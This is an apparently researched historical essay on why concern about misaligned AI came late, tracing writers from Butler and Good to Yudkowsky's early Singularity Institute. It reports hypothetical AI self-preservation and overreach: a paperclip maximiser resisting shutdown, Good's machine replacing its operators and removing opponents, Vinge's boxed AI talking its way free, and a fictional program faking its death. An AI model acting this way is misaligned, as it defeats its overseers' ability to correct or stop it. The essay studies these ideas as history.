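# Why concern about misaligned AI came late, and what early plans to build AGI said about safety

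## What was recognised late, and by whom?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good. People who work on it worry that a machine more capable than its makers could pursue some other goal so effectively that nobody could stop it. The English writer Samuel Butler voiced part of this worry in 1863, when he warned that machines would one day rule over people. Organised work on giving advanced machines the right goals began only around 2001, at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit founded a year earlier to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Most of the people who now do such work came to it after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*.

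Concern about misaligned AI covers several different beliefs, and it is hard to explain why it came so late without separating them. Some are much older than others, and different groups adopted them at different times.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, sets the bar at human performance or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence goes well beyond AGI. Bostrom defined it as an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Burden and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that he deliberately left open how it would be built. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design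 better machines, which then design even better ones.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A war that killed half of all people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered.

Writers use "alignment" both for a problem and for a property of a system. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) gives Ngo and colleagues' definition, which is the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Neither definition specifies whose values count. The glossary allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole,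 so an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned in one sense but not in another.

A misaligned AI is one that competently pursues goals its makers did not intend, so a chess program that crashes doesn't count. The standard example comes from a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Somebody tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it keeps its overseers from interfering because it would make fewer paperclips if they switched it off.

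Capping the order at a million paperclips would not ensure that the machine shuts down safely, because it can never be quite certain that it has made a million. It may have miscounted, or a gamma ray may have upset its hardware. Each recount raises the probability of success a little, so the machine keeps counting, and a planet-sized machine would count better than a small one. It follows its order throughout without doing what anybody meant. The story assumes a machine that maximises one quantity without limit. Burden and colleagues note that people do not behave like that, and that nobody knows whether a generally intelligent AI would.

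### Five beliefs

Someone who calls misaligned AI an existential risk, and who works on it, usually holds all of these at once:

1. Machines could take control.
2. That would be bad for people.
3. The machines' goals would be wrong by default, that is, unless somebody took special care over them.
4. Giving them the right goals is technically hard.
5. Work on this should start now.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to take over and did not mind. In a 1995 interview with Charles Platt for *Wired*, he forecast that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Platt suggested that such machines would bring about humanity's demise. "But I don't consider it a demise," Moravec replied, because he thought the robots would continue humanity as children continue their parents. He was not worried about their goals either. A household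 robot would have its owner's best interests at heart "because that's how it's programmed", and customers would buy each new generation because they liked the last one. On this view, ordinary programming and customers' choices would give robots good goals, so no special research effort would be needed.

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early arguments, reproduces a passage from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* in which he granted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but argued for rushing ahead anyway. He reasoned that a virus or an asteroid would come sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture would stand a better chance against it. In 1988 he still accepted that the machines could do harm, though he later denied that it was harm.

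Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), is one of those who still defend this outlook. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urges people to embrace it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that they might one day be our "successors". His disagreement with the safety community is therefore partly moral, since he thinks it is wrong to try to control the machines.

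According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders of the Singularity Institute started out assuming that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality. If that were true, a takeover by superintelligent machines would be good, and an earlier one would be better.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts this premise. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, where intelligence means something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Although people sometimes read more into it, the thesis shows only that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, not that one is likely. The claim that goals will be "wrong by default" also requires an explanation of how bad goals arise, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways. Developers may specify an objective that is an imperfect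 proxy for what they want (goal misspecification), or a system may learn a goal that fits its training data but apply it wrongly in new situations (goal misgeneralisation).

Another argument links wrong goals to loss of control. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, and Bostrom later made the same argument under the name "instrumental convergence". A machine cannot pursue any goal after it has been destroyed, and it can usually pursue its goal better with more resources. If they are right, a machine could come into conflict with people even if its goal is not hostile to them.

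The claim that AI will go wrong by default is separate from the claim that it is hard to get right. A car leaves the road if nobody steers it, but steering is easy. The claim that alignment is hard therefore needs its own arguments, and Burden and colleagues summarise one from Soares and colleagues about a machine with an off switch. If the machine places too little value on the switch being pressed, it resists shutdown. If it places too much value on this, it has reason to force its overseers to press the switch. If it values this just enough to be indifferent, it has reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The argument applies to machines that maximise expected utility, so other designs might be easier to correct. People still disagree about whether alignment has proved hard.

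One can also accept the difficulty without thinking that people must solve it beforehand. In 1982, the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle the questions on which an ethical machine seemed to depend. He then raised the possibility of building an ultra-intelligent machine first and asking it for the answers.

The case for starting now doesn't require a firm view on what goals AI would have by default or how hard alignment is. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes what it calls an ultra-minimal argument: reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it, and credible risks of that size deserve attention. Even a reader who thinks alignment will probably be easy could accept each step.

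Even specialists differ on these beliefs. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how things might go wrong. Many thought the main threat was takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to that view than expected. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that members of "the AI safety community" (the people who treat misaligned AI as a possible catastrophe and work on it) do not all hold the same views.

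### The groups

At least six groups came to the concern at different times.

- Early AI researchers and their mathematical colleagues, among them Alan Turing and Good, wrote of machines taking control in the 1950s.
- The Extropians were a transhumanist movement, which is to say that they hoped to use technology to go beyond human limits. Their mailing list, begun in 1991, discussed superintelligence at length, and Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AGI developer Ben Goertzel later developed ideas from it in print.
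- The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, turned from hastening superintelligence to the problem of its goals within about three years. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.
- Effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and argument where money and effort do the most good, took up the subject in the 2010s. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, made it a focus area in 2016. Not everyone came along. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, recounts that the *Vox* journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference in 2015, at a time when the idea of a machine takeover still felt fanciful, and has since lamented how wrong he got it.
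- Machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, came round later still. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a participant's memoir of twelve years of argument, the sceptics lose heart only in the 2020s. Before that, the author recalls, "AI safety" had entered the mainstream in a version with the existential risk taken out. This is the memory of someone with a stake in having been right.
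- Company founders are the odd case, since some of them met these ideas well before most of their own profession. Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. To hear about AGI is of course not yet to fear it.

The groups overlap, and they did not change their views independently. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians' list and other mailing lists on 1 January 2000. Seven months later he co-founded the institute.

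### What came when

The early statements below come from *AI Risk & Opportunity* and *Timeline of AI safety*. "Organised effort" means an institution with staff or money, so mailing lists don't count.

| Belief | An early clear statement | First organised effort that rested on it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could take control | Butler, 1863: machines will "hold the real supremacy over the world" | Singularity Institute, July 2000, in order to hasten superintelligence |
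| That would be bad for people | Butler, 1863, in the same essay: people should destroy every machine | Singularity Institute after its change of aim, by about 2003; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005 |
| Their goals would be wrong by default | Norbert Wiener, 1960, on machines that outstrip the people who set their objectives | Singularity Institute, with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, June 2001 |
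| Giving them the right goals is technically hard | Edward Fredkin, 1979, on the challenge of matching machines' goals to people's | Singularity Institute's research on alignment, by about 2003 |
| Work on this should start now | Good, 1970: "not too early", and someone should start an association | Singularity Institute, by about 2003; Open Philanthropy's money followed from 2016 |

Most entries in the right-hand column come from one small organisation, within a span of three years. The gap between statement and effort is shorter for more specific beliefs, falling from well over a century for machine rule to 24 years for the technical problem. Wiener's entry is the least secure, because he saw that objectives given to a cleverer machine could go wrong but did not quite say that they will go wrong unless somebody prevents it.

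A list like this also makes the past look more farsighted than it was. A commenter on *AI Risk & Opportunity* objected that the timeline was cherry-picked and left out the many capable people who doubted the whole idea. When asked for published doubts from before 1993, the commenter answered that people do not write rebuttals of ideas that are not yet popular. That seems right. An early statement shows that one person could see the point, but everyone else's silence could mean either disagreement or lack of interest.

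There is no single measure of how late recognition came. Turing wrote about the possibility of machines taking control in 1951, when electronic computers were only a few years old, and it is hard to see how he could have done so much earlier. Specialists recognised the problem of default goals sometime between 2000 and 2003, after half a century of AI research. Effective altruists and machine-learning researchers recognised the need to start work a decade or two after that, and whether they were late also depends on how much time there turns out to have been.

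Several of the dates are disputed, most importantly when MIRI changed its aim. MIRI's own history places Yudkowsky's realisation between 2000 and 2003, the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts the shift "around 2003", and Burden and colleagues find the date unclear. The institute's tax filings complicate all three accounts because, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, they gave its purpose from 2000 to 2006 as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", "Friendly" being Yudkowsky's word for reliably benevolent. The founders may have wanted a benevolent machine from the start but assumed that benevolence would come with intelligence.

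Two smaller discrepancies concern dates. Good wrote his best-known paper on the intelligence explosion in 1965 and published it in 1966, though he had described the idea in 1959. MIRI dates its change of name to 2013, while Burden and colleagues date it to 2012. According to MIRI, the term "alignment" came into use more than a decade after the work began, so searching old texts for the word makes the concern look more recent than it is.

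Records of the Extropians' early discussions are lacking. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reported that subscribers to their mailing list had agreed to keep discussions from before 1998 private. A reader then found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, and the paper's author conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. The list's first five years are still closed to outsiders, and some members may have settled their views on superintelligence during that time.

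## What did writers on machine intelligence see before 1993, and why did so little follow?

By 1993 a handful of writers had together touched on all five beliefs behind today's concern about misaligned AI. I. J. Good came closest to holding all five, and in 1970 he asked for an association to deal with the dangers, but nobody seems to have started one. The first organisation that roughly fits his description, the Singularity Institute, appeared thirty years later and began by trying to hasten superintelligence.

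The fullest guide to these texts is *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser compiled in 2012 while he ran the Singularity Institute. He quotes only short extracts, and some of the originals read differently in full. Several are works about something else, with only a paragraph or two on the danger.

### From Butler to Wiener

In an 1863 essay, Samuel Butler described machines as a new line of evolution. He thought people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. Over the ages, he expected, people would become the inferior race. He wanted people to start destroying all machines immediately, so he believed that machines could take control, that this would be bad, and in a sense that work should start now. He did not discuss the machines' goals, which would not matter if every machine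 were destroyed.

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing argued that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not explain what the machines would do with that control or whether people should be concerned.

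Turing may not have been entirely serious. The Oxford University Press blog article *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* presents him as mocking the alarmists of his day. *Erewhon* is a satire, and Turing also joked that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity. The article adds that in 1952 he expected it to take at least a century for a computer to pass his test for thinking, and that he called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote". But in another 1951 broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought it a reasonable cause for anxiety. The article *Irony with a Point* takes a middle view, that Turing was teasing intellectuals who feared for their jobs before he turned to what intelligent machines would do next. Few people could have studied the *Heretical Theory* talk at the time, because it was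 published only after his death.

In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. He pointed out that a machine may finish acting before its operators can step in, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His argument applies to any machine that acts too fast for its operators to stop, even if it isn't superintelligent.

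### I. J. Good

Good worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. He wrote about intelligent machines repeatedly between 1959 and 1982, and his views changed over that time.

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) began as a lecture at an IBM laboratory. Nearly all of it is about the brain and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. On the last page he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer need to work. It could end in Utopia or in the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He did not say how to do this or suggest that it might be difficult.

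Good's one practical recommendation was to do more research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, as a safety measure. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a critical size, so the world might pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He expected the research to lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

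Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave more attention to motives. He thought that "properly 'motivated'" machines could offer political and economic advice, and would need to, because their own existence would cause unemployment and overpopulation. He considered the objection that machines have no motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, and replied that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive. He added that machines might turn out to have feelings. The missile example is a good answer because it separates having a goal from having feelings, and the modern worry about misaligned AI depends on that separation.

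Good was more optimistic about politics in that essay. He thought that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If the Americans and the Russians built the first two, he wrote, the machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join up. He called this a possible route to world government. He did not ask whether the combined machine would keep taking orders from the United Nations or anyone else.

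Good drafted his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in 1963. It opens by asserting that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Gizmodo notes that people who quote the paper on the intelligence explosion almost always leave this sentence out. In the famous passage, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but people who quote it often omit this proviso too.

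That proviso is circular, because people can learn from the machine how to control it only if they already control it well enough to get an honest answer. Good did not mention this, but he did see that the machine might be a disaster. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the world, and proposed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He wrote that the human race might survive indefinitely or become redundant, and that these matters seemed to him "very real and urgent".

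By the end of the decade he had thought harder about control. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in the first issue of an environmental journal, Good (1970) explained why standing ready to switch off the machine's power, as some people had suggested, might fail. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his explanation. The machine could recommend who should operate it, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and recommend paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

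In Good's scenario, the machine at first only gives advice, which people take because it is good or because it suits them. By the time anyone wants to switch the machine off, nobody with access to the switch is willing to do it. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians". The comparison suggests that he was still thinking of supervising a finished machine. He did not describe research on how to build one with the right motives.

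He argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about it. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, with the association's help. At the time he expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so 1980 was four years before the earliest date in his range.

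Unlike people who treat human extinction as the outcome to avoid above all, Good thought some outcomes were worse. He gave a value of zero to a "zombie world" in which unconscious machines had replaced humanity. He thought many human societies had a negative value because most people lived in misery and a few in luxury.

In 1982, Good wondered whether to build the machine first and ask it to solve ethics. This has the same circularity as in 1965, because people would have to judge the machine's moral advice without having settled the questions themselves. One defense of the idea is that an adviser only has to be truthful, which may be easier to build in than goodness. Good himself said only that nobody could rule the approach out. By 1998 he was gloomier. In an autobiographical note quoted in James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of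 his 1965 paper should be "extinction".

Other writers did read I. J. Good. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's sentence about survival almost word for word, added that the machine might instead take over, and said that a merely intelligent man could hardly predict its effects. Vernor Vinge quoted the 1965 paper in 1993. But the remarks on superintelligence in Good's 1970 article, which contained his proposal, seem to have gone almost unnoticed until about 2012. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* then cited the article alongside the papers of 1959 and 1965, 32 years after the proposal's deadline.

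### From Minsky to Vinge

In 1984 Marvin Minsky, a prominent MIT researcher who helped found AI, wrote an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*. He warned against giving a machine a goal without understanding how it would pursue it, because the machine may have misread the wish. He thought the greatest danger would come from programs designed to make themselves more powerful. His warning is close to the modern worry about misaligned AI, but he published it in a work of science fiction.

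Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, took a calmer view in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He listed milestones on the way to machines far more capable than a single human, estimated when they would come, and suggested ways to use the rapid growth in technology well. His main concern was how society would absorb so much change so fast, and he said little about the machines' goals.

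In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec urged people to rush ahead despite the danger. He thought they had "very little choice" if human culture was to remain viable.

Vinge was a computer scientist and novelist whose fiction later influenced Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. He argued that locking the machine up would not help. He asked readers to imagine themselves shut in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The argument resembles Good's about the power switch, because in both the machine escapes by being useful.

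The table gives the beliefs that each text contains. "Partly" means that the author raised the point without arguing for it in full.

| Text | Machines could take control | Bad for people | Goals wrong by default | Technically hard | Start now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, by destroying machines |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes, perhaps in irony | Not stated | No | No | No |
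| Wiener, 1960 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Good, 1959 | Yes | Possibly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Good, 1965 | Yes, unless docile | Possibly | No | No | Yes, by building the machine |
| Good, 1970 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Good, 1982 | Not the subject | Not the subject | Partly | Yes, for ethics | No |
| Minsky, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Partly | Possibly | No | No | Partly |
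| Moravec, 1988 | Yes | Granted, but accepted | No | No | No |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement, but the two columns on goals have very few firm ones. An author who expected machines to take control, but thought their makers could simply give them a suitable aim, had no reason to propose a research programme.

### Did the pioneers worry, or did they think AGI was far away?

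Some prominent pioneers of machine intelligence did worry, including Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky. According to Oxford University Press, newspapers of the late 1940s and early 1950s also warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and one article raised the possibility of extinction.

Statements by the people who were worried count against this. Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. Vinge thought that very few people in the 1950s had seen what was coming, and he doubted that even the mathematician John von Neumann had. Von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge believed that he meant ordinary technical progress. The whole field was tiny, so a few worried authors may have made up as large a share of it as worried authors do today. That would explain why there were few warnings,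 but not why nobody answered them.

Perhaps, then, the pioneers privately thought that AGI was remote, whatever they told reporters. The best evidence is in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. It describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence, 42% of whom expected a computer with adult human intelligence to be more than 50 years away. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also cautious. In 1963 he pointed out that the brain had an estimated ten billion or so neurons, while simulated networks had a few thousand at most. He did not expect much from work on such networks for a decade or two.

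Muehlhauser also found that the best-known boasts of the period are less reliable than people assume. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The same article called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could travel around the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many kinds of work.

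Even after these corrections, many predictions were optimistic. In 1957 Simon expected machines to handle the full range of problems that humans do "in a visible future", and a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In the 1972 survey, 27% of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years and another 32% within 50, so most thought that they or their children might live to see them.

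The belief that thinking machines were far off can therefore explain why Shannon and the 42% were silent, but not why the optimists were. Minsky is the hardest case to explain. He made his confident forecasts in the 1960s but wrote his afterword in 1984, by which time he was telling journalists that current expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field) rested largely on 20-year-old techniques. If fear had depended only on how soon people expected the machines, he would have warned people in the 1960s, when he thought they were close.

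The explanation fits the period after about 1973 much better. Muehlhauser found that few experts from then on discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. The collection is not large or representative, but the drop agrees with the histories of the field he read.

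### Was the danger too strange, or too abstract to work on?

Some parts of the argument were hard to see. In 1962 the British computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good cited this to show that very intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. Good also missed part of the argument. He worried in 1962 that machines would fight each other, but assumed that if two machines agreed, everyone else would benefit.

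Fiction writers, however, did imagine machines pursuing their goals in ways nobody intended. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve and protect people end up interfering in every part of life and lobotomising those who resist. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program learns to protect itself and acquire resources, then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Magazine readers could follow such plots, but it was perhaps harder to see that they described a general property of goal-seeking systems. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued for this only decades later.

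Researchers also had no system to experiment on. Good reported in 1959 that he could find no proper account of the perceptron's performance, only a rumour that it could tell squares from circles. Frank Rosenblatt, its inventor, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it. It is hard to imagine a useful experiment on the motives of such a device, and researchers might reasonably have decided to wait for a better one.

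Theoretical work could have started earlier, though. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described a learning machine whose "character" a teacher would shape with two signals. Pleasure tended to fix the character as it was, and pain tended to disrupt it and let it change. Good likewise expected to teach his machine by positive and negative reinforcement, as one teaches a child. Without building such a machine, anyone could have asked whether it would learn to pursue its teacher's goals or merely the signal. Good came close in a 1962 footnote, where he asked under what circumstances a machine should reinforce itself, but he answered for a machine that sorts objects into classes. The association he proposed was for discussion, which needs no equipment. The Singularity Institute had no working AGI to study in 2001 either. It is unclear whether earlier theorists would have made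 progress.

### Did failure and science fiction make the subject disreputable?

After the early 1970s, researchers had professional reasons to keep quiet about general intelligence. Around 1973 DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, cut its funding for AI. The British government, relying on a critical report by James Lighthill, ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Anyone who talked about machines taking over would have confirmed the critics' view. At a panel in 1984, when business was booming again, McDermott and other senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to a collapse, which they called an "AI winter".

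Embarrassment over failed forecasts is unlikely to be the complete explanation, because it can't have silenced people before the forecasts failed. Muehlhauser puts the peak of optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973. Good published his papers of 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970 in that period, when it was respectable to expect human-level machines, and no association followed.

The field's turn away from general systems may explain why the silence about misaligned AI lasted. According to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, as Muehlhauser reports, the field moved from general problem-solving to expert systems during the 1970s because general systems were very hard to build. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but the money went into expert systems. AI therefore regained its reputation and funding but not its interest in AGI, and people who don't expect to build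 AGI have little reason to think about what goals it would have.

Science fiction also hurt the subject's reputation. Good complained in 1965 that people left the intelligence explosion to science fiction, and pleaded that it was "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Where he published made him easy to dismiss too. His 1962 essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that included his pieces on precognition and "explosive telepathic fields", as well as another contributor's method for encouraging clairvoyance in rats.

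Fiction may have kept cautious scientists away from the problem, but it also kept the idea in circulation, and some of them first encountered it there. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, a self-improving computer takes over the planet during an arms race between superpowers. In the same year, a writer named Cade used much of the same reasoning to argue that a government would have to give such a machine all its data, because restrictions would spoil its advice, and that a machine with all the data and the best advice would in effect govern. Minsky published his own warning in a science-fiction book.

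### Did some of them want the machines anyway?

Moravec is the clearest example of someone who saw the danger and was not deterred, because he counted on intelligent machines to protect civilisation from other disasters. The opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper reflects a similar idea. If humanity needs the machine to survive, each year of delay also adds to the danger, and safeguards that slow the work are not obviously good.

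This doesn't explain why the field at large didn't act. Moravec was unusual in publishing such a view, and Good's example shows that a person could want the machine soon and still call for safeguards. Someone who depends on a machine for survival has more reason than anyone to make sure it works as intended.

A milder form of the same attitude seems to me the likeliest explanation for the early optimists, though the evidence is thin.

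These writers expected great benefits and assumed that whoever built the machine would choose its purpose. Good dealt with the matter in one sentence in 1959. In 1962 he considered that a machine might be selfish, but he worried that it might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead.

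## Why did the Singularity Institute begin by trying to hasten superintelligence, and why did it stop?

Unlike I. J. Good and the other early optimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute at 20, did not want a machine's makers to choose its purpose. He believed that a superintelligence would work out for itself what was right and do it, and that people who built in their own values would build in their mistakes too. He also feared that a war with nanotechnology might destroy humanity before a superintelligence could help. If he was right, building one as soon as possible was also the safest course. Between 2000 and about 2003 he stopped believing that such a machine would automatically be good, and the institute began working on how to make it good.

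### Optimism and the fear of nanotechnology

Yudkowsky described his early beliefs in a series of blog posts in 2008. Many are on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote them as lessons in clear thinking, with his younger self as the bad example, which is a reason to compare them with the several older documents that survive.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalls that at nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle argued against people who thought the Earth would soon run out of resources. He came away seeing two sides, the scientists and engineers who had raised everyone's standard of living and the opponents who had once resisted smallpox vaccination and steam engines. When people said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of seeking applause or covertly trying to regulate technology out of existence.

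By 17 he was on the Extropians' mailing list and already impatient with it. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He said other subscribers had talked of introducing this person to the group but nobody had, because "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people". He also said that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful than nanotechnology.

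Nanotechnology here means machines that build things molecule by molecule. They seemed able to create almost limitless wealth, but a machine that can build anything can also build copies of itself. A commenter on *Raised in Technophilia* calculated that if each machine copies itself every six minutes, one becomes about a thousand in an hour, a million in two hours and a billion in three. Another commenter doubted that anyone would design a machine able to feed on whatever was near it, and expected a smaller accident to lead to strict regulation first.

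Yudkowsky worried more about weapons. In 1997 or 1998 he joined a debate about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnological attack. Some technophiles thought defense would be easy and spoke of unassailable diamond walls. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every bit. By the end of the debate he had realized for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. Nuclear weapons had not led him to that thought, because he did not think they were likely to kill everyone.

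Yudkowsky came to existential risk through nanotechnology rather than AI. He had already planned to build AI as fast as possible, and he recalls that he now had a new reason, which was to build it before nanotechnology arrived. His 1999 email *Re: purpose of AIs* supports his account. He told the list that the purpose of AI was to create something substantially smarter than humans, thereby ending human history "before it gets ugly (nanotechnological warfare, et cetera)". He admitted that nobody really knew what would come next, but thought it was probably better than carrying on at the human level.

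### From the mailing list to the institute

Yudkowsky expected progress to be very fast once machines did the research. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagines AIs taking over the research when computer speeds are doubling every two years. If the first doubling takes them two years, they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speeds would in theory be infinite. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but a great deal could happen first.

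Yudkowsky's *Re: extropians-digest* (1996) preserves an exchange on the list with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had written that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings. Hanson raised the obvious objection that the result depends on how quickly the task gets harder. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the one before, every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. If it takes three times as much, progress slows down.

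The Extropians had sophisticated debates about such questions. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) collect fifteen posts from one in September 1998, in which Vernor Vinge took part. Hal Finney opened it by asking whether people could understand posthumans, the beings that might succeed them. If people cannot, it may seem pointless to plan what such beings should want. Yudkowsky made a similar point in an email of December 1999, saying that anyone who knew what the AIs would do would have to be that smart already. But it is possible to know what a superior mind is aiming at without being able to follow its methods. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves, for example, but can predict with some confidence that the champion will win.

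Yudkowsky's emails are safer evidence of what he thought in 1996 than *Staring into the Singularity*. He wrote the first version of that essay in November 1996, but a reader of *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* noticed that the essay mentions the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist. The earliest copy the reader could find dated from 2000, after the institute was founded.

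By 1999 Yudkowsky was also writing for people outside the list. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors" (Yudkowsky, 1999). He thought nobody would dispute that something smarter than humans might appear within a few million years, and argued from there to AI and devices that link brains with computers. Hans Moravec had also been happy to hand over to successors, but Yudkowsky, unlike him, wanted an organisation to bring them about.

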